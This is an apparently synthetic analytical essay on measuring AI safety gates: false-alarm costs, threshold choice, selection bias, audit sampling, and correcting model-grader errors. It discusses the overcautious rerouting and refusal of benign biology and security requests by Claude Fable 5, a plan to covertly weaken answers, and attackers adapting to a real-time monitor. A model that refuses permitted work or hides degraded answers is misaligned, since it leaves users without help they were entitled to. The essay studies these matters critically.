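The benefit of a correct intervention and the harm of a false alarm are usually uncertain. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to an older formula by Peirce that uses the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm, and notes that neither is known in most medical applications. Researchers therefore plot net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities and compare it with treating everyone and treating no one. In the running example, treating everyone would be a bad choice because it would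 prevent 700 harmful outcomes but spoil 49,950 good answers.

### Mild and severe fixes

The precision a gate needs depends heavily on what happens to the people it wrongly flags. In the table, one harmful outcome counts as ten spoiled answers, and a wrongful account ban counts as a hundred spoiled answers.

| Fix | Repair rate | Damage rate | Cost of each damaged case | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
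| Rewrite, or transfer to a similar model | 70% | 5% | 1 | 0.7% |
| Refusal | 100% | 100% | 1 | 9.1% |
| Account ban | 100% | 100% | 100 | 91% |

The example gate's precision of 8.3% is easily high enough for the rewrite but just too low for refusal. It is far too low for automatic bans, since 9,990 of the gate's 10,890 flags are wrong. A ban may also stop later attempts by the same user, but even if each correct ban prevented ten harmful outcomes, the precision needed would only fall to 50%, six times what the gate achieves. Developers can use one gate for several interventions by setting a separate threshold for each, and can have a person review each case before banning anyone.

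### How Claude Fable 5 reroutes requests

Anthropic chose a fairly mild intervention when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. The system passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user it had done so. In its launch post, Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal" and reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

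This figure is a flag rate averaged over everyone's sessions, though a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US described it as a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. The practitioner also said that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often than that. The average could be accurate even if the safeguards interrupted security professionals throughout the day.

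In a small test by the pseudonymous author seconds0, Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of 120 academic multiple-choice questions, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. In Anthropic's apps, a student asking one of the blocked biology questions would therefore still have received an answer from Opus 4.8, probably one just as good. The false-positive rate for biology was very high, but the damage rate for questions this easy was probably low.

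The same false alarm did more damage in other cases. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that developers using Fable 5 through its API got a refusal when a request was flagged, unless they had set up a fallback. The older model is also a worse substitute for difficult tasks. The engineer Addy Osmani complained that the system had downgraded his work on a statistics calculator for clinical trial data, and said the problem was precision.

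One flag can also affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifiers again. The classifiers also read files and search results, so users may not know what caused the switch. An evaluation that compared only the first rerouted answer with Fable 5's answer would underestimate the harm.

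Researchers were angriest about Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5 less useful for developing frontier models, because the system would weaken answers without telling the user. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called losing access in this underhand way "appalling" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible. A false alarm does more harm when the intervention is hidden, even if the answer is the same, because a researcher who doesn't know about it may rely on the weakened answer instead of rephrasing the request or using another model.

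In August, Anthropic announced a more precise gate, with a retrained biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It also began sending flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, so each remaining false alarm should do less harm. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Fable 5 still handed off requests about virology, toxicology and drug design, so professional biologists gained much less than students and patients.

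### When the harm could be catastrophic

Anthropic says it accepted so many false alarms in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic. The argument is sound in principle, because the precision needed approaches zero as v grows. Suppose 10 sessions in a million seek help with a biological weapon, and the gate catches all of them while flagging 5% of sessions. The gate then raises about 5,000 false alarms for each true one. If the fix is refusal, the intervention is worthwhile when one harmful outcome is at least as bad as 5,000 refused requests. With the running example's repair and damage rates, the threshold is about 360. A biological attack seems far worse than either threshold requires.

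Most harmful conversations wouldn't lead to an attack, even without a safeguard. Suppose an attack would cost $100 billion and a wrongful refusal costs $1. If one harmful conversation in 10 million would lead to an attack, preventing one harmful conversation is worth $10,000 on average, and refusal is justified. If the chance is one in 10 billion, preventing one is worth $10, and refusal costs 500 times what it saves. Nobody can measure this chance directly. Anthropic found in tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help, which makes the higher estimates more plausible but doesn't prove them.

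The argument also requires that the safeguard change what attackers can do. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding. If weaker models could do the same work, blocking it in Fable 5 probably prevented little harm. Anthropic had other reasons to act, since the Amazon researchers' report had led the US government to impose export controls that took the model offline.

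A safeguard also needs to be compared with a more precise gate. If the only alternative considered is no safeguard, a large enough v would justify refusing every request, even at a prevalence of one in a million. A gate that raises more false alarms than a more precise one has to prevent more harm in return. Anthropic reports that the biology classifier it introduced in August still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. If the new classifier catches nearly as much as the old one did, most of the false alarms it removed had added very little protection.

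The launch decision may still have been right, because the better classifier didn't exist yet. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months. Compared with that, a user whose biology question went to Opus 4.8 lost almost nothing, since they would have been using Opus 4.8 during the delay anyway. The case for the wide margin weakened once a more precise classifier was possible.

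False alarms can also, in rare cases, do great harm. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine. A wrongly flagged request usually wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but occasionally it might delay a useful treatment. If a safeguard is justified by a small chance of catastrophe, the case against it should include the small chance of losing something comparably valuable.

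## Selection effects when the fix is tested on flagged cases

The fix in the running example repairs 70% of the harmful conversations that the gate flags. Developers usually measure this kind of rate by collecting cases where the model gave a harmful answer, running the fix on them, and counting the acceptable results. Some of those results would have been acceptable even without the fix, because a model's answers vary between attempts.

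### Regression to the mean

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt in 60% of samples, and the gate flags one of those answers. If the system deletes it and draws another, the new answer will be acceptable 40% of the time. A fix that has no effect beyond this redraw would therefore appear to have a 40% repair rate, and a fix with a 70% repair rate would add only 30 percentage points. If all 900 flagged harmful conversations were like this, that fix would repair 630, but redrawing alone would repair 360.

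This is an example of regression to the mean. Cases selected for an extreme measurement tend to be less extreme when measured again, because the first measurement was partly due to chance. Francis Galton first described the effect after noticing that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that the effect is easily mistaken for a program's effect when there is no comparison group. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* reports that admitting only patients whose scores exceed a cutoff can be enough to cause it, and a gate's threshold is this kind of cutoff.

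Regression to the mean may help explain why people in the control groups of alcohol counseling trials often report drinking less by the end. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, questioned 967 people in New Zealand twice, six months apart. Scores tended to fall more among people who had scored higher the first time.

Whether the 40% is a real benefit depends on what the gate reads. If it reads the finished answer, a redraw spares the user a harmful answer 40% of the time, and the only mistake is to credit the fix's special method for this. If it reads only the prompt, the answer the fix replaces would have been acceptable 40% of the time anyway. The fix then reduces the rate of harmful answers to this prompt from 60% to 30%, so it prevents half of them rather than 70%.

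There is no standard amount to subtract, because the success of a redraw depends on how much prompts differ. If every prompt produced harmful answers half the time, a redraw would succeed 50% of the time. Suppose instead that half of the prompts did so 90% of the time and the other half 10%. The average would be the same, but nine in ten harmful answers would come from the first group, and a redraw would succeed only 18% of the time. In general, if m is the average chance of a harmful answer and v is its variance across prompts, then

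share of harmful answers that a redraw repairs = 1 − m − v/m

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this kind of variation in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. Prompts that a model complied with more often were also less stable, so instability was greatest among the prompts a fix would have to handle. Larger models may be more consistent.

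Grader errors add to the effect, because a case wrongly labeled harmful will often get the right label next time. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of the prompts changed label with one grader and 27.3% with another.

### Rerunning cases without the fix

To correct for this, developers can add a control arm by rerunning the flagged cases without the fix, using the same settings, number of attempts and grader. The difference between the two arms is the fix's own effect. Medicine sometimes does this with a crossover trial, in which each patient receives both the treatment and the control. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* notes that such trials need a gap between the two periods and may not be feasible if the treatment has lasting effects. Developers rarely have this problem with a language model, because they can start both runs from the same saved conversation.

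A control arm can reverse a conclusion. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested self-repair, in which a model sees its failed program and the test results and tries to correct it. A 1.5-billion-parameter coding model solved 56.6% of tasks on its first attempt and 68.8% after up to eight rounds of self-repair, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. But when it instead retried from the original prompt, up to the same number of times, it solved 74.9%. Self-repair solved 28% of the tasks that failed on the first attempt, while plain retries solved 42%.

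Verma attributes the disadvantage to the model anchoring on its first attempt. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. The disadvantage was no longer statistically detectable in a model with 7 billion parameters, so it may not apply to much stronger models, but tests of those models still need the control.

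*FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) used a more elaborate control for a gated fix. Its system watches an AI agent working at a command line and gives it a targeted instruction when the agent reaches a state that preceded earlier failures. For example, if the agent is about to finish after starting a server that will shut down with its session, the system tells it to relaunch the server separately. Agarwal and Jain compared this system with four alternatives on 14 tasks, with two attempts at each.

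| What the agent received | Successful attempts out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Targeted instructions | 17 (61%) |
| Nothing | 11 (39%) |
| Generic advice at the same moments | 10 (36%) |
| A general instruction to verify its work | 11 (39%) |
| A general request to reconsider | 12 (43%) |

The second row is the rerun control. The third row separates the effect of the instructions' content from the effect of interrupting the agent. Targeted instructions beat generic advice by 25 points, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 46 points. Agarwal and Jain also co-founded the company that develops the software.

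In the larger experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each of 87 tasks twice without any intervention and failed 43 times. In 19 of those failures, its other attempt at the same task succeeded. In a test without a control, a fix that did nothing would therefore have seemed to correct about 44% of the failures.

Selecting prompts by their past failures can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" previously caused models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results on these prompts predicted changes in ordinary use. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of change 54% of the time. Having the new model answer a representative sample of past conversations predicted it 92% of the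 time. Regression to the mean probably explains only part of this gap, since the challenging prompts are also unrepresentative in other ways.

### Why a repair rate belongs to one threshold

Moving the gate's threshold changes which cases reach the fix, and some cases are harder to repair than others. The table divides the 1,000 harmful conversations in the running example by gate score, with the fix assumed to work better at higher scores.

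| Gate score | Harmful conversations | Repair rate in this band | Overall repair rate if the gate flags this band and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 500 | 80% | 80% |
| High | 300 | 65% | 74% |
| Moderate | 100 | 35% | 70% |
| Low | 100 | 20% | 65% |

The current threshold lies just below the moderate band, which gives the 70% repair rate. The stricter threshold, which catches 80% of harmful conversations, lies just above that band. A team that measured the fix at the stricter threshold and then switched to the current one would expect to repair about 669 conversations but would repair only 630.

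This affects the choice of threshold. With the rates in the table, moving from the stricter threshold to the current one prevents 35 more harmful outcomes instead of 70, but still spoils about 400 more answers. To justify the current threshold, a harmful outcome would have to be at least about 11.4 times as bad as a spoiled answer, instead of 5.7 times.

The pattern could also be reversed, for example if the highest scores went to long, detailed answers that are hard to rewrite. Developers can check by measuring the fix's repair rate in each band, and they should run the control in each band too. If a plain redraw repaired 10% of conversations in the top band and 30% in the moderate band, the fix would add 70 percentage points in the top band but only 5 in the moderate band.

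### What the model would have done

When a gate blocks a request before the model answers, nobody sees what the answer would have been. The refusal looks like a success in the log even if the model would have done nothing wrong. In one test from *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the safety classifier WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful prompts, but without it the model gave harmful answers to only 3% of them. The 100 blocks could therefore have prevented only about three harmful answers.

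Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have failed to return, so the recorded outcomes come only from released defendants, who are not representative of all defendants.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that wanted to use machine learning to approve or reject small loans. When the algorithm would have rejected a loan that an officer approved, the records showed whether the borrower repaid it, but there was no repayment to observe for loans that the officer rejected and the algorithm would have approved.

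A team that wants to make its gate more permissive faces a similar problem. In the running example, moving from the current threshold to the stricter one would let through 8,092 conversations that the gate now flags. If the logs contain only the corrected answers, anywhere from 0 to 8,092 of those conversations could be harmful. The true number is 100, but the team would need other evidence to know that.

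Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. AI developers can more simply store both the original and the corrected output. A judge can't both release and detain the same defendant, but a developer can generate the model's ordinary answer without showing it to the user. If the gate reads finished answers, the system already has the original and only has to keep it. A grader can then compare the two versions and tell a repair from an unnecessary intervention.

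Storing both the original output and the one produced with the intervention has drawbacks. When the gate acts before the model answers, generating the original takes extra computation. Developers also have to protect a growing collection of harmful text. With agents, the original may be a command that would delete a database, which the developer can record but can't safely run on the real system to see what would happen.

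Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased if only selected patients receive the definitive test. Estimates of a gate's accuracy can be biased in much the same way if nobody labels the conversations it lets through.

### When the gate also grades the results

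If the gate is also the grader, the results don't show its mistakes. In the running example, it would label the 100 harmful conversations it missed as benign, so its true-positive rate would appear to be 100%. If the system also retried each flagged answer until the gate accepted it, the repair rate would appear to be 100% too, and the measured residual harm would be zero regardless of how much remained.

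In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) tested various safety instructions and a content filter on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using malware requests, jailbreaks and benign prompts. The same classifier decided which answers to replace with a refusal and which final answers counted as harmful. Abdulkadir acknowledges the limitation that the filter and the safety scores would share any blind spot in the classifier.

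One version of the filter replaced every answer that the classifier gave at least a 50% chance of being harmful. Yet with no safety instructions, the same classifier labeled 90% of the filtered jailbreak results harmful. Unless the cutoff for grading was lower, it must have been labeling refusals as harmful, perhaps because its input included the jailbreak prompt as well as the reply. Grading with the filter's own classifier may therefore have made the filter look much worse than it was, though such circular grading usually makes a system look better.

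Using a different model from the same family may not be enough. *aipsy-judge* (2026) argues that a grader trained with the same company's methods shares the blind spots of that company's models and tends to favor answers from its own family. This conclusion supports the rival judge that the paper promotes, which is a conflict of interest. A grader from another company may not be very independent either, since Yang found that combining judges from different companies did little to reduce their shared misses.

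It is safer to have people label a sample of the results, including some that the gate passed. Some tasks don't need a judge model. Agarwal and Jain used automated tests of whether the agent had completed its task, such as whether the server was still running. Tests this clear are available for some harmful actions by agents, but for few harmful conversations.

### Choosing the best result on the test data

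Suppose a team tests 20 combinations of gate and fix, each on 100 different harmful cases, and every combination really prevents 63% of the harm. Chance will typically move each result by about 5 points in either direction, so the best of the 20 will, on average, appear to prevent about 72%. If the team retests the winner on new cases, its score will probably fall back towards 63%, another example of regression to the mean. If the team tests every combination on the same cases, difficult cases will lower all the scores together, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

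Abdulkadir compared 48 configurations on the same 50 prompts of each kind and did not use a fresh set for the final figures. Without safety instructions, one version of the filter reduced the success rate of malware requests from 48% to 38%. With other combinations of instructions, the same filter's effect ranged from a reduction of 12 percentage points to an increase of 2. A filter that only replaces answers with refusals shouldn't make malware more common, so the increase is probably noise. With 50 prompts and a success rate near 50%, chance alone typically moves a result by about 7 points.

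The final score is too optimistic for the same reason when a team computes it on the data it used to choose a threshold or the weights for combining two detectors. Cunningham and colleagues chose their weights this way for Constitutional Classifiers++, and the largest gain Vasudev and colleagues reported came from the best of four variants. Choosing even a single threshold involves many comparisons if the team tries every possible value.

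To avoid this, developers can divide their cases into three sets: one to train the gate and design the fix, one to choose the threshold and the best combination, and one to calculate the final figure once. If they adjust the system after a disappointing result on the third set and test it there again, that set has become part of the selection process. Similar prompts should go into the same set, since a reworded copy of a training prompt isn't really a fresh case.

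Agarwal and Jain partly took this precaution. They tried 13 configurations for one model, then fixed the final rules and their analysis plan before the controlled experiment so that they couldn't change the rules in response to its results. But the tasks came from the same pool they had used to develop the rules, so the experiment shows that the instructions worked on new attempts at those tasks, not that they would work on new tasks.

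When the behavior is rare, a team may be reluctant to set aside a third of its harmful cases. Cross-validation can use the same cases for both selection and testing if the team repeats the whole selection process within each training portion. If the team chose the threshold on all the data first and cross-validated only the gate, the estimate would still be optimistic.

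## Estimating missed cases and true rates from imperfect labels

In the simplest form of verification bias, a team labels only the conversations its gate flags. The team never finds any that the gate missed, so the gate's recall appears to be 100%.

Labeling some of the unflagged conversations doesn't remove the bias by itself. Suppose the team labels every flagged conversation and a random tenth of the others. It finds 900 harmful conversations among the 10,890 flagged ones and 10 among the 98,911 unflagged ones it labeled. Calculated from the labeled conversations alone, recall is 900 out of 910, or 98.9%, and the false-positive rate is 9.2% instead of 1%. Both are too high because the labeled set contains all the flagged conversations but only a tenth of the unflagged ones.

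Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. As *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains, it starts from the share of verified patients who have the disease, calculated separately for those who tested positive and those who tested negative. It then applies each share to all the patients with that result, verified or not. For a gate, if a is the harmful share of labeled flagged conversations and b is the harmful share of labeled unflagged ones, then

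recall = (flagged × a) / (flagged × a + unflagged × b)

In the example, this is 900 / (900 + 100), or 90%, which is correct.

The correction assumes that, among conversations with the same gate result, harmful ones are no more likely to be labeled than benign ones. Random selection ensures this, but relying on user complaints does not. If half of the unflagged conversations that users reported were harmful, and the team treated those reports as a random sample, the correction would estimate about 495,000 missed harmful conversations. Precision is more robust because it stays unbiased when the choice of conversations to label depends only on the gate result, though not when that choice also depends on other information about the conversation.

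### Why a random audit usually finds nothing

A tenth of the unflagged conversations is far more than most teams could label by hand. A random sample of 5,000 of the 989,110 unflagged conversations would contain about 0.5 missed conversations on average, so about 60% of such audits would find none.

| Misses found | Chance | Estimated misses in all traffic | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 100% |
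| 1 | 30% | 198 | 82% |
| 2 | 8% | 396 | 69% |

No audit result can produce an estimate equal to the true recall of 90%, because each miss found adds 198 to the estimated number of misses. Finding no misses is also weak evidence that the gate is good, because at 95% confidence there could still be about 590, which would put recall at about 60%.

### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

Two-phase sampling makes better use of the same 5,000 labels. In the first phase, the team gets a rough measure of suspicion for every unflagged conversation, such as the gate's own score or the score of a second detector. In the second, people label a random sample in which suspicious conversations have a higher chance of selection. Each labeled conversation then gets a weight equal to the inverse of that chance:

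estimated misses = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the labeled conversations, yᵢ is 1 if conversation i is harmful and 0 if not, and πᵢ is its chance of being selected for labeling. A miss that had a 1 in 4 chance of selection counts as four misses, because on average three others like it went unlabeled.

Suppose a second detector marks 10,000 of the unflagged conversations as suspicious, and these contain 90 of the 100 misses. The table compares ways to divide the labels. The standard error is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true 100 misses.

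| Suspicious conversations labeled | Others labeled | Misses found on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 at random from both groups | | 0.5 | 140 |
| 1,200 | 3,800 | 11 | 57 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 23 | 65 |
| 4,500 | 500 | 41 | 140 |

A simple random sample would need about 30,000 labels to match the second row. The last row finds 80 times as many misses as random sampling but is no better overall, because it has so few labels outside the suspicious group that any miss found there would count as nearly 2,000.

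Even the better designs can't rule out a large number of misses that neither detector flags, and the standard error doesn't show this weakness. If the team labels 2,500 conversations from each group, it will find a miss outside the suspicious group in only about one audit in 40. In the other audits, it will estimate about 90 misses, which is close to the truth. But finding none in 2,500 labels outside the suspicious group allows for about 1,170 misses there, compared with a limit of 590 from the random audit. Two-phase sampling still gives a better estimate when the second detector is good, and it gives the team real misses to learn from.

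No weighting can account for conversations that have no chance of selection. Suppose the team labels only the suspicious group, and the rest contains 500 misses in a language that neither detector handles well. The team would still estimate about 90 misses and a recall of 91%, but the true recall would be 60%. Every conversation therefore needs some chance of selection, and the team needs to record that chance when it draws the sample.

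An audit can miss a whole source of traffic in this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people generated the 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so an audit that sampled from the classifiers' logs could not have selected any of these exchanges.

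### Comparing the gate with a second detector

Teams sometimes have people check only the cases that at least one detector flags. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* considers this design for medical tests, where researchers give two tests but usually confirm the disease only in people with a positive result. If the two detectors' misses are independent, the team can estimate the gate's recall by taking the harmful conversations that the second detector caught and calculating the share that the gate also caught.

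Suppose the second detector catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. If the two detectors' misses are independent, the gate flags 720 of those 800, which gives the correct recall of 90%, even though nobody has looked at the 20 conversations that both missed. But if the misses have a correlation of 0.43, the median Yang found between language-model judges, the gate flags about 772 of the 800. Its recall then appears to be 96%, and both detectors miss 72 conversations instead of 20.

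Anthropic's self-assessment study, by Zhang and colleagues, similarly compares a detector with another classifier. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction asking it to state whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, whether Claude refused, and why. This takes little computation because the conversation is still in the model's working memory. Claude Fable 5 identified 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate.

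These percentages show that self-assessment can reproduce most of a stronger classifier's judgments with few resources, but they don't measure how many harmful conversations both detectors missed. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of the conversations that careful human reviewers would call harmful, and self-assessment catches 78% of those. The true recall of self-assessment is 62% if it misses every harmful conversation the classifier misses, and 82% if it catches them all. The classifier's mistaken flags add more uncertainty, since self-assessment's score rises when it repeats them and falls when it doesn't.

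The lower figure may be closer to the true value. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, explains that Claude learned self-assessment from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Claude can therefore inherit that model's blind spots. If the classifier that supplied the reference labels has the same blind spots, they won't lower the measured recall.

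The article also reports that recall rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, at the same false-positive rate. In another experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, and recall for the missing category hardly fell. So Claude seems to have learned something more general than a list of forbidden topics, but this kind of test can't show whether it recognizes harms that the reference classifier misses.

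There are two more reasons not to treat 78% as a gate's true-positive rate. First, the study includes potentially harmful requests even if Claude refused them, but those cases count as benign in this report. Second, the figure comes from people who weren't adapting to self-assessment. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a way to block attackers in real time, their success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which attempts it blocked and try again. Anthropic instead runs it in the background and groups the flags by organization each night for its safety team.

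Self-assessment's discoveries in use are better evidence that it adds something. Since June, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. 凤凰网 reports that in one investigation it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer. A confirmed discovery like this proves that the other detectors missed cases, though self-assessment may miss some too.

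### How grader errors hide an improvement

The calculations so far have treated the labels as correct, but grading errors can hide almost all of a large improvement. Suppose a model grades all million conversations in the running example. It correctly labels 95% of harmful outcomes as harmful (its sensitivity) and wrongly labels 0.5% of acceptable outcomes as harmful.

| | Truly harmful | Correctly labeled harmful | Wrongly labeled harmful | Total labeled harmful |
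|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the intervention | 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | 5,945 |
| With the intervention | 370 | 352 | 4,998 | 5,350 |

The intervention reduces harm by 63%, but the number of conversations the grader labels harmful falls by only 10%. This is because nearly all of those labels are false positives, and the intervention doesn't affect how often they occur.

The same grader would be equally misleading in an audit for missed cases. It would label about 5,040 of the unflagged conversations harmful, of which 95 really were. Taking those labels at face value would put the gate's recall at about 15%. The grader could still be useful as the second detector in a two-phase audit, since people who checked those 5,040 conversations would find 95 misses, compared with an average of half a miss in a random sample of almost the same size. That assumes the grader recognizes the gate's misses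 as well as it recognizes other harmful cases, which is optimistic.

In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction. If h is the true rate of harm, s the grader's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, then

observed rate = sh + f(1 − h)

Solving for h gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

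h = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Without the intervention, the corrected rate is (0.5945% − 0.5%) / 94.5%, or 0.1%. With it, the corrected rate is 0.037%, so the correction recovers the 63% fall. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula requires a grader that is better than chance, meaning s must be greater than f. If s is only slightly greater than f, small errors in the data cause large errors in the corrected rate.

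The correction is also very sensitive to f when harm is rare. If the team assumed a false-positive rate of 0.4% instead of 0.5%, it would estimate 2,056 harmful conversations without the intervention and 1,427 with it, a fall of 31%. If it assumed 0.55%, it would estimate 471 without the intervention and minus 159 with it. In all three cases, the estimated number of harmful conversations prevented is about 630, because the grader's false positives cancel when one count is subtracted from the other. A team that is unsure of its grader's false-positive rate can therefore report the number prevented with more confidence than the percentage.

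Grading only the flagged conversations, with and without the fix, also avoids most of the problem, because the fix affects only those conversations. Harmful cases make up 8.3% of them, so the grader's false positives matter much less. The grader would label 905 flagged conversations harmful without the fix and 310 with it, a 66% drop, compared with a true drop of 70%. The 100 missed cases still need a separate audit.

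This works only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes a similar point about using one set of human labels to correct a grader's results for several models. The mistakes may differ because a fix changes an answer's style as well as its content. If the grader wrongly labeled 5% of the fixed answers harmful, perhaps because refusals repeated parts of dangerous requests, the measured fall would be only 13%. Developers should therefore estimate the grader's error rates separately for ordinary and fixed answers.

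### When the correction has nothing to work with

The formula gives zero or a negative number when the observed rate is no higher than the grader's false-positive rate. The Bristol Vaccine Centre illustrates this with a test that has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If 12.5% of people test positive, the estimated prevalence is 10%, but if 5% do, the estimate is zero. The estimate can also be zero when some people have the disease, if fewer people than expected test positive by chance.

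If an automated check never reports a problem, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can't be above zero, whatever error rates are assumed for the check. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The automated check flagged nothing in 100 simulated conversations, so only independent labels could have revealed the 23 defects that a human reviewer confirmed.

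In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, including 114 that described problems with the cart or with confirming orders. But its scoring form had no category for these, so it marked 113 of the 114 as problems with "brand voice". The final verdict depended only on whether the agent crashed, failed to respond or broke a fixed rule, and didn't use the scores. A team that gets a result of zero should look at what could have made the check report a failure before trying any statistical correction.

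### How much a model grader is worth

The correction needs estimates of s and f, which usually come from a calibration set of cases that both people and the grader have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty in those estimates. In the symbols used here, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − h)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

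where o is the observed rate, n the number of cases the grader labels, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of benign and harmful cases in the calibration set. Grading more conversations shrinks only the first term. When harm is rare, h² is tiny, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from f.

Nearly all the calibration labels should therefore go to benign cases. In the running example, the best ratio under the formula is about 320 benign cases to each harmful one. Lee and colleagues' shortcut for choosing the ratio gives 53 to 1, because it uses the grader's observed rate, which is about six times the true rate here. Even with 5,000 calibration labels divided at the best ratio and an unlimited number of graded conversations, the standard error would be 0.11 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.1% rate the team is trying to measure.

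The team would do better to skip the grader and have people label 5,000 random conversations, which would give a standard error of about 0.045 percentage points. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which a corrected model grader beats using the same number of human labels directly. To do so at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a grader that was equally accurate on harmful and benign cases would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. A grader with a sensitivity of 95% would need a false-positive rate below about 0.085%.

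Those conditions are much easier to meet when the two outcomes are about equally common. Even so, Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none met the conditions. GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly weak model by current standards, did meet them on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Newer graders should do better, but when harm is rare, they must make very few errors to meet the conditions.

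*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a more common outcome. GPT-5.4 judged whether 65,704 pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar. The analysis corrected the results with the Rogan–Gladen formula and repeated the calculation 10,000 times, varying both the sample of papers and the grader's error rates, to get confidence intervals. This is a good way to include both sources of uncertainty in the final estimate. But 3 errors in 94 are consistent with a false-positive rate of either 1% or 8%, so a calibration set of this size would be too small to estimate the rate of a harm that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

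Prediction-powered inference also combines human and grader labels. It takes the grader's rate across all the traffic and adds the average difference between the human and grader labels in the calibration set. This works if the calibration set is a random sample of the traffic. But if half of the calibration cases are harmful, the grader in the running example labels 47.75% of them harmful instead of 50%. The method then adds 2.25 percentage points to the grader's rate and estimates that 2.8% of conversations are harmful, 28 times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 0.1%, because it only requires the grader's error rates to be the same in the calibration set as in the traffic. If the team knows each calibration case's chance of selection, weighting the cases to account for it would also fix the problem.

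A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the grader affects the estimate:

estimate = human rate in calibration set + λ × (grader's rate in all traffic − grader's rate in calibration set)

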